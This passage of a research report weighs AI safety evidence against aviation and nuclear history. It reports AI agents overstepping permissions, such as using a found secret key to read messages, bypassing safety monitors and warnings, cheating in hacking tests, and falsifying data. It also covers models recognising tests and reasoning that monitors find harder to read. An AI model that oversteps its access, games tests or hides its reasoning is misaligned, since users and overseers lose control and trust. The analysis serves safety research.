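This suggests that failure depends on more than the length of a task. The model may be bad at some kinds of work even when the task is short, and good at others even when it is long. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others, which fits that explanation. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon will be dependable on a four-hour job.

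The ratio is uncertain, however, because METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the true 50% horizon were 10 hours, the ratio would be 0.31, almost exactly what we would expect from a constant failure rate. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, so the ratio depends partly on the shape of curve METR chose. The horizon estimates are otherwise fairly stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated them for 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error.

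People who want to leave an agent unsupervised would like to know its 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the failure rate were constant, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

The trend over time more strongly supports the view that capability improves reliability. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in very similar ways, and expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same. Later models therefore become reliable at tasks that earlier ones completed only half the time. But people also give better models harder work. If a company always assigns the longest tasks that its agents can complete half the time, half of those tasks will fail however capable the agents become.

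### Fifteen models tested for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench's 50 tasks, agents serve simulated airline customers, but the researchers used only 26 of them because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

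They calculated 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Results varied between runs for every model |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with failing tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were in their work | Recent models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
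| Safety | Had another AI model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while an overall score based on the first three groups improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench but minimal on GAIA. τ-bench's customer service tasks offer fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open-web tasks, which may explain the difference.

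Larger models were generally more robust and broke fewer rules, but smaller ones were often just as consistent or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from one run to the next.

The researchers tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so new models can fail less often than old ones without scoring much higher. To measure robustness, for example, they divided an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions by its accuracy under normal ones. An agent that improved from 50% to 90% under both conditions would get the same score, although it would make far fewer mistakes. The overall score has grown slowly, which shows that the remaining failures are nearly as erratic as they used to be.

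Until agents always succeed, two that are equally accurate can differ greatly in how safely a company can use them. Rabanser and colleagues accept that capability will eventually solve this problem, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep devising harder tasks.

The study covers a narrow range of work, with one software set-up for each group of tasks. The AI model that judged safety may also have made mistakes. τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so each one counts for almost 4% of the accuracy score. The study didn't test deliberate attacks, so its findings concern accidents more than security.

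How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be very useful if a programmer reviews every change, but it would be unacceptable if it changed a hospital's records unsupervised.

### Safety tests that measure capability

A rising score on a safety test may not mean that developers have made progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests closely tracked the models' general knowledge and reasoning, and the computing power used to train them. Companies could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one.

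A model with more factual knowledge will score higher on an honesty test that consists of questions about whether common misconceptions are true, even if its developer has done nothing to make the model honest.

A more capable model that gives fewer false answers does less harm, which partly supports the view that capability brings safety. But if every more capable model improves in this way, a developer can't credit the improvement to its own care. It is easier to judge whether safety work is succeeding with tests on which more capable models don't automatically do better. *Safetywashing* recommends defining safety research by goals that researchers can measure separately from capability. The paper predates most work on agents, so its findings may not apply to newer tests of whether agents obey restrictions.

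### Whether agents stay within their permissions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than two months earlier. OpenAI ran most of these tests without the additional safeguards that protect ordinary users:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
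| Did so after instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety monitor had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Misbehaved seriously in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra is more capable and did better on every row. However, OpenAI had also changed its training, from the initial data to how it graded the model's behaviour, and had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. The comparison therefore can't show how a more capable model would have done with the same safety training as before.

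The last row covers 54,218 tasks, on which OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Astra searched for such credentials more often than Sol did, even though it was flagged for serious misbehaviour less than half as often. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags.

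Britain's AISI, however, found in September that Astra took unauthorised actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. So a model can improve on its developer's tests while getting worse in situations they don't cover.

In July, AISI reported that every model it checked for cheating in hacking tests had tried to cheat, which it defined as taking actions outside the rules of the task. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The three successive OpenAI models showed no steady improvement, and the differences between them are small enough that they may be due to chance.

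All such results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. When OpenAI excluded cases from its own simulated coding work in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

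Similarly, after its models broke into real organisations' systems, Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment that severe. It also found that biased reasoning, one of the faults it examined, had become less common in newer models, which it suspected was due to better training.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Companies use other AI models to check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

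OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none, so monitors had less evidence. It also had more control over what it wrote. In one set of tests, OpenAI asked models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this much control over its written reasoning could also leave out a plan its developer would object to.

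Growing capability may be part of the cause. A model that has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem leaves a record that others can read. Astra could do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that this ability went along with Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The company is still investigating why.

The loss was partial. Monitors with access only to the models' actions were better at interpreting Astra's behaviour than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage in secret, a monitor with access to everything and set to report anything suspicious almost always caught it, though a monitor that sensitive will also raise more false alarms. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent.

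In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said that its worst findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to avoid detection, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. But OpenAI counted misbehaviour in the 54,218 coding tasks with a monitor that read the models' reasoning, so the flags may have dropped from 73 to 34 partly because Astra's reasoning revealed less. The tests in which OpenAI checked the models' actions are stronger evidence that Astra behaves better.

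Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts feared that rivals would adopt and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. A leader can evidently spread risky practices as well as good ones, and this one may also make models more capable.

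### Attack and defence

Astra resists hijacking much better than Sol. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in web pages and documents, 96.23% of attacks failed against Sol and 99.79% failed against Astra. The security company Gray Swan tested the two models with 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. OpenAI credits training its models against an automated attacker, so this is another improvement that required deliberate work.

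Small error rates matter even more for security than for ordinary tasks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Astra is also much better than Sol at attacking other systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests against current software and hardware, with no weaknesses planted in advance. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. OpenAI has made its model harder to hijack, but the model also poses a greater danger to other people's computers.

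Defenders can use the same skills. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses, and AISI has used frontier models to look for errors in the set-up of its own research platform. OpenAI is investing in automated tests that use its models to attack the barriers around its research systems.

A lead can therefore help security if the leader protects its model and gives defenders access before attackers have anything similar. But defenders still have to fix the weaknesses they find. A hospital that can't afford to replace old equipment stays vulnerable even if an AI system identifies every fault in it.

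More capable models also need stronger protection during development, which can delay safety work. When OpenAI paused some projects in August, it moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, but that work was also delayed.

### AI systems that do alignment research

More capable models could also help make other models safer by doing safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude worked as an automated alignment researcher. Claude tried to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. It proposed a training method, tested it and used the results to improve the next attempt.

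For all ten faults, Claude found methods that raised the models' safety scores without making them less capable. On deception, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers' method closed 20%.

The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not used in its research, and on models more than four times as large as those it had worked with. This makes it less likely that Claude had merely found tricks for passing particular tests. In the earlier paper *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used a similar agent to reduce flattery, political bias and vulnerability to some jailbreaks.

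These results support the argument that safety researchers benefit from frontier models. They also suggest that a company could reduce the trade-off between safety and speed by using more capable AI to speed up safety work. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and Claude's advantage over the human researchers may have come partly from running many experiments, which would reflect speed more than insight.

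In one study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so using more AI doesn't necessarily make the results safer.

Researchers also already knew how to measure the ten faults, so Claude could try a method, see whether the score rose and try again. It could not rely on a score in this way for a fault that existing tests miss, or for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. If the automated researcher were misaligned, people would have to check its work closely, which would be harder if they could no longer read its reasoning.

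## What happened to the leaders in jet aviation and nuclear technology

Frontier AI companies have been ahead for only a few years, too short a time to show how a lead affects safety in the long run. Jet airliners, nuclear weapons and nuclear power have longer histories, so for each we can examine who led, what the leader did with its lead, who learned from the failures, and what eventually made the technology safer.

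### The first jet airliner

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946 because it wanted an airliner more advanced than existing ones. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service, and no other jet did so until 1956. It cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners, so the air inside its cabin pushed outward about 50% harder than usual.

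On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline BOAC stopped its Comet flights. Engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on airworthiness, listed every cause they could imagine and thought fire was the most likely. De Havilland modified the Comets to deal with each possibility. The minister responsible let flights resume on 23 March, although nobody knew what had caused the crash. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

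Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Government engineers put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. After 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones, the metal tore at the corner of a window. The cause was fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. Wreckage from the Comet lost near Elba showed the same damage beside a window in the roof. That aircraft had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

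De Havilland had expected each Comet to last 10,000 flights, and it had tested the cabin more severely than the rules required. The rules called for a test at 1.33 times the normal pressure difference, and de Havilland tested at twice. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains how this extra care misled the company:

1. The Comet's squarish windows concentrated stress at their corners. At double pressure, the metal there stretched permanently, which made it more resistant to fatigue.
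2. In 1953, after Comets had entered service, de Havilland used the same piece of cabin for a fatigue test. It survived 16,000 cycles of pressure, far more than the company needed.
3. The Comets that carried passengers had never undergone the double-pressure test, so their window corners lacked this accidental protection.

The company had also calculated the average stress over two or three inches near the corners, which came to 28,000 pounds per square inch. Government engineers later estimated that the stress at the very edge was about 43,000, or two-thirds of what the metal could withstand.

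Even without these errors, one test could not have proved that every Comet was safe. Under high stress, some aircraft built to the same drawings last at least nine times as many flights as others. If de Havilland had tested the strongest aircraft in such a batch, the weakest would have failed before 1,800 flights.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) did not blame de Havilland, because the company had followed the good engineering practice of the time. The Comet is therefore a poor example of a leader cutting corners. De Havilland used part of its head start to run extra tests, and passengers died because the company was the first to encounter a danger that nobody fully understood.

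The Comet's return to service in March 1954 is more troubling. No rival jet was carrying passengers, so Britain had enough of a lead to keep the Comet on the ground until investigators found the cause. Officials let it fly again after ten weeks. Nobody at the inquiry accused them of wilfully taking unnecessary risks. They seem to have believed that the modifications covered every likely cause and that they didn't need to wait.

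Other manufacturers learned from the failure without suffering it themselves. Britain held the inquiry in public and published the findings, including de Havilland's mistaken calculations. In 1956 it began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests. Boeing designed its 707 to be fail-safe, meaning that if one part cracked, others would carry the load and stop the crack from spreading. Modern rules combine this approach with regular inspections for damage.

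De Havilland lost its lead. A redesigned Comet returned to airline service in October 1958, the same month the Boeing 707 began carrying passengers, and Boeing went on to dominate the market.

### How airlines came to share their mistakes

Aviation became safer both because investigators studied crashes and because airlines began to share reports of near misses. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

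Two years later, the US government set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to send accounts of their errors to the agency that can punish them. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how analysts now combine anonymous reports with other data to identify hazards before they cause accidents. It puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airliner at less than 1 in 98 million.

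Gupta (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, summarises a study of the same name by Will Hunt, who asked whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt unsafe AI. Hunt interviewed experts from across the industry and found little evidence of a race to the bottom, but some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Gupta emphasises the industry's measured approach, which starts with uses of AI that are not critical to safety.

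Several features of the industry help explain this result. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until regulators certify it. A crash makes the news everywhere and can frighten passengers away from airlines that had nothing to do with it. Manufacturers and airlines also face large claims from victims' families. A company that rushed an unsafe system into service would therefore risk more than it could gain from a few months' advantage.

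However, Hunt's finding has limited bearing on frontier AI, because aviation avoided a race partly by keeping the least predictable kinds of AI out of flight controls. Regulators had no accepted way to certify a system whose behaviour nobody could fully explain. An industry that waits for such a method gives up speed for safety, which frontier AI companies have so far not done.

China's record in aviation suggests that a country can lead in safety without leading in the technology itself. China came late to both civil aviation and nuclear power, but Schmidt Sciences quotes Jeffrey Ding as saying that it has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in both. He calls this puzzling and says China often leads the world on measures of safety. Chinese airlines mostly fly Western aircraft, so they benefit from decades of engineering by others and from the lessons of earlier accidents.

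### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's safeguards did not prevent Boeing, the manufacturer that had gained most from the Comet's failure, from building an unsafe aircraft. In December 2010, its European rival Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that used about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, but in the summer of 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing quickly chose to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because developing a new aircraft would have taken years longer.

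The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in that situation. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know the system existed.

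On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing began work on a correction and reminded pilots of an emergency procedure. The FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the plane keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people.

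In 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on commercial pressure, mistaken technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification. Britain had a similar system in the 1950s, and the Comet inquiry judged it essentially satisfactory because manufacturers should feel responsible for their own work. But the system depends on a regulator that can tell when a manufacturer has stopped being careful, and Boeing's long record made that harder.

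Boeing hurried the 737 MAX because it feared losing customers to Airbus. With a five-year lead, it might have built a new aircraft instead, so people who want a wide lead could cite the MAX in their favour. But any leader with a commercial rival will sometimes fear losing customers, and a wider lead doesn't remove that fear for good unless the rival gives up.

Foreign regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before either the leading manufacturer or the leading regulator acted. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and most other countries followed before the US Federal Aviation Administration did so on 13 March 2019. The aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing lost about $20 billion because of its unsafe engineering, but only after the crashes had killed hundreds of people.

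### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had one of the clearest leads any country has had in a dangerous technology when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

American leaders used their nuclear lead with some caution. They put nuclear research and production under a civilian commission, and President Truman kept the decision to use the bomb for himself. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air and did not use the bomb to break the blockade.

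In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. From Moscow's point of view, the plan would have stopped Soviet research while the Americans still had a monopoly. China could raise a similar objection to Amodei's proposals.

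Work on the weapons continued throughout. Two weeks after presenting the plan, the United States tested a bomb on a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to American government figures, the country's stockpile grew from two weapons at the end of 1945 to 170 at the end of 1949.

The laboratories were not especially careful either. At Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the first bombs, the physicist Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation in August 1945 while stacking metal bricks by hand around a plutonium core. Nine months later, the same core killed Louis Slotin when his screwdriver slipped during a demonstration. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand and controlled them from a distance. It had no rival at the time, so competition doesn't explain why it continued the experiments by hand after Daghlian's death.

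The lead was also shorter than American officials believed. In July 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. A leader that planned to start its safety work in 1950 would have lost its monopoly before the work began.

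Losing its nuclear monopoly made the United States hurry. A scientific committee advising the government, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work to go ahead in January 1950, five months after the Soviet atomic test. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb less than a year later.

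### Locks on a rival's weapons

One of the most important safety devices for nuclear weapons came 13 years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. By 1960 the United States had placed many weapons with its allies in Europe. Members of Congress who visited the bases found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some places with only one American sentry to stop anyone from flying away with them.

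A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were fairly simple combination locks. In later ones, the lock sits deep inside the weapon and blocks part of the arming process until someone enters the right code. Entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

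A lock protects only against people who don't have the code. It doesn't stop a president from starting a war, and engineers needed other devices to keep a fire or a fall from setting off a bomb's explosives.

American officials then wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. In December 1962, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech, knowing that Soviet officials would hear about it. American scientists also discussed it with Soviet colleagues at conferences. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is hard to know how much the American disclosures contributed.

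In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. Fear of accidents gives a leader a reason to help every rival, so it can't fully explain the difference. Ding argues that it also depends on how complicated the technology is. A leader can share a simple technology by describing the general idea and letting the rival's engineers do the rest. For a complicated one, the engineers also need practical know-how, which people acquire by working together. Working together requires trust between the two countries' scientists and may reveal how the leader's own weapons work.

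In the 1960s, the Soviet Union needed little more than the idea of permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, to develop its own. By the 1990s, PALs had become much more sophisticated, and the United States did not share them with China. It did help Russia protect its nuclear material in that decade, after scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had built close working relationships. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training, but not PALs. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared the Americans might hide a "kill switch" in any device they supplied.

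Ding studied only a few cases, and other things changed along with the technology, including how hostile the countries were. But if his explanation is right, a leader may have to build scientific ties with its rival years before it has anything to share.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It warns that technical help with safety might also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that cooperation on risk management or incident reporting may be less dangerous. The case for sharing is weaker for AI than it was for PALs, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, while a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The exception is when researchers can separate a safety method from the capability it brings.

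Nuclear ties between the United States and China show how easily such cooperation can lapse. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began working together on nuclear science, power and safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. The United States led in all these fields, and China was eager to learn. In 2016 they opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation working to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

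### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The United States also had the world's largest nuclear power industry when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply.

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, but the operators there closed off the leak in time. As with the TWA crash, one company had information that another needed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that a similar error could be serious, but his warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

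Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the electricity companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of engineers, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. It also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and tells every operator what to check. INPO rates the plants and reveals the ratings at private meetings of chief executives, so a company that runs its plant badly is embarrassed in front of its peers.

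In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why the companies accepted this. Each depended on all the others to avoid an accident, for three main reasons:

- **Public opinion.** Few people distinguish between one company's reactors and another's, so a second meltdown could have ended nuclear power in the United States.
- **Regulation.** After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily shut other reactors of the same make, including those that had not had an accident.
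- **Money.** American law makes every reactor operator help to pay for a major accident at any plant. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor.

The companies could also be open with each other because most had a local monopoly on selling electricity. A company in Pennsylvania would not lose customers by telling one in Ohio how to run a reactor safely.

Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on pressure from other companies and partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a severe assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

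American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after INPO's creation, but the government also tightened its rules after 1979, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone. INPO also didn't catch every danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressurised water. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, which makes companies more candid but prevents the public from judging its work.

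### Where AI differs

Some of the conditions that made these technologies safer are weaker or missing in frontier AI:

| Condition | Jet airliners | Nuclear weapons, 1945–1949 | US nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see failures? | Yes, crashes are hard to hide | Rarely, because of secrecy | Mostly, since operators must report them | Sometimes |
| How long does a design last? | Decades | A few years | Decades | Months |
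| Who can stop unsafe use? | Regulators | The government that owns the weapons | Regulators | Mostly the developers themselves |
| Do engineers understand failures? | Usually, after an investigation | The basic physics, yes | Usually | Often not |

Secrecy hinders shared learning, which depends on reliable accounts of what went wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI companies disclose too little about their tests and safety measures for anyone to verify their claims or decide who is liable for harm. They propose new rules for safety documents that draw on nuclear energy and aviation software. AI failures can also be easier to conceal than the loss of an aircraft, because a company may be the only one to know that its model tried to escape from a test.

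The speed of AI development also limits how much developers can learn from an investigation. The Comet inquiry reported ten months after the Naples crash, and its findings still applied to every pressurised airliner then being designed. A ten-month inquiry into an AI accident might describe a model that nobody uses any more, though its findings about security or company management could still be useful.

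The Comet's engineers did not fully understand metal fatigue, but they could reproduce the failure in a tank, measure the stress and change the shape of the windows. AI developers can often reproduce a model's bad behaviour without knowing what inside the model causes it, so they may train it to behave well in tests while leaving the cause in place. De Havilland's test gave false confidence because the cabin it tested differed from the ones it sold. A model that detects a test and behaves differently gives developers similar false confidence.

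In one respect, AI is easier to test than aircraft. The Comet inquiry considered it practically impossible to test large numbers of cabins, and no two were quite alike. An AI company can make exact copies of a model and run them through a million simulated tasks without risking anyone's life, if the simulation is secure.

Established safety methods help only if developers use them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies of replacing these methods with ill-defined alternatives to speed up military adoption of AI. It argues that models in military systems should meet the same risk thresholds as other equipment on which lives depend. The AI Now Institute, which published a report on this work, says the military is introducing AI in ways that often conflict with the standards long applied to nuclear systems.

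The shared interest that held INPO together is weak in AI too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no regulator shut down Anthropic's or Google's models, and no law made those companies help pay for the damage. AI companies also compete for the same customers, so one company's accident may bring business to another. A law that spread the cost of a major accident across all frontier developers would give each a financial reason to inspect the others. It would work less well across borders, because an American law could not make a Chinese developer pay.

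Engineers in aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. After the Comet crashes killed dozens of people, the industry could ground the aircraft, find the cause and correct the design. That method suits AI accidents of a similar size, but it can't be the main protection against a loss of control so severe that people would have no chance to make corrections.

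## Whether safety standards reduce accidents in other industries

Aviation and nuclear power became safer after engineers turned the lessons of accidents into industry-wide rules. It is hard to say how much the rules contributed, because technology, training and public pressure changed over the same years. In studies of cars, factories and chemical plants, some safety standards seem to have prevented many deaths and injuries, while others made no detectable difference.

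### Why a better safety record proves little

Companies that are already careful can meet a safety standard more easily than careless ones, so they are more likely to adopt it. Because of this self-selection, adopters may have fewer accidents even if the standard has no effect.

Suppose 100 careful factories have two injuries a year each and 100 careless ones have six. Then 80 of the careful factories and 20 of the careless ones adopt a safety standard that has no effect on injuries. The adopters average 2.8 injuries a year and the others 5.2. Anyone who compared only these averages would conclude that the standard nearly halves injuries.

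Selection can also hide a real benefit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that companies that struggle to cut pollution may join a voluntary programme to learn from better ones. The programme would then look less effective than it is, because its members had more trouble cutting pollution to begin with.

Companies that adopt a safety standard may already have been safer than those that don't. To measure the standard's effect, researchers have to estimate how many accidents the same companies would have had without it. The studies differ mainly in how well they do this.

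### Boilers

Engineers often cite steam boilers as an early success for standards. On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and set up a board to write rules for building and inspecting boilers. Other states wrote different rules, which made it hard for manufacturers to sell the same boiler everywhere. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then produced a common code that states and cities could adopt as law. Its first edition dates from 1914.

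The rules could be precise because engineers could estimate the pressure at which a boiler would burst. For a cylindrical boiler, they multiplied the strength of the metal by its thickness and by the relative strength of the seam, then divided by the radius. They divided the result by a safety factor, typically five, to get the highest pressure at which the boiler should run. For example, a boiler with a radius of 30 inches might be made of half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and have a seam 80% as strong as the plate. It would burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so its limit would be about 147.

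An inspector could measure the boiler, check the calculation and test the shell with pressurized water. If the boiler failed inspection, the owner could not legally use it.

Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though engineers raised steam pressures. The rules probably helped, since they dealt directly with the cause of many explosions, but comparing the years before and after them can't show how much. Steel also improved, electric motors replaced steam engines in many factories, and insurance companies had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s. A better test would compare states that adopted the code early with similar states that adopted it late.

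### Cars and their drivers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal minimum safety standards for vehicles sold in the United States. The first federal standards date from the mid-1960s. *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report for NHTSA, estimates how many people seat belts, air bags, better brakes and other equipment saved between 1960 and 2012. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports that 31 technologies reduced deaths.

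Kahane calculated how many people would have died without the equipment, using deaths recorded in a national database and NHTSA's earlier estimates of how well each technology works. For example, suppose seat belts halve the chance of dying in a crash and 100 people died while wearing one. Without belts, about 200 people would have died in the same crashes, so the belts saved about 100 lives.

Vehicle safety technology has saved 613,501 lives since 1960, more than 330,000 of them through seat belts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

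This estimate measures the effect of the equipment, only part of which was due to the standards. The count starts several years before federal standards existed, and manufacturers would have installed some of the equipment without them. NHTSA was also assessing its own work, although it published its methods and the underlying evidence on seat belts is strong.

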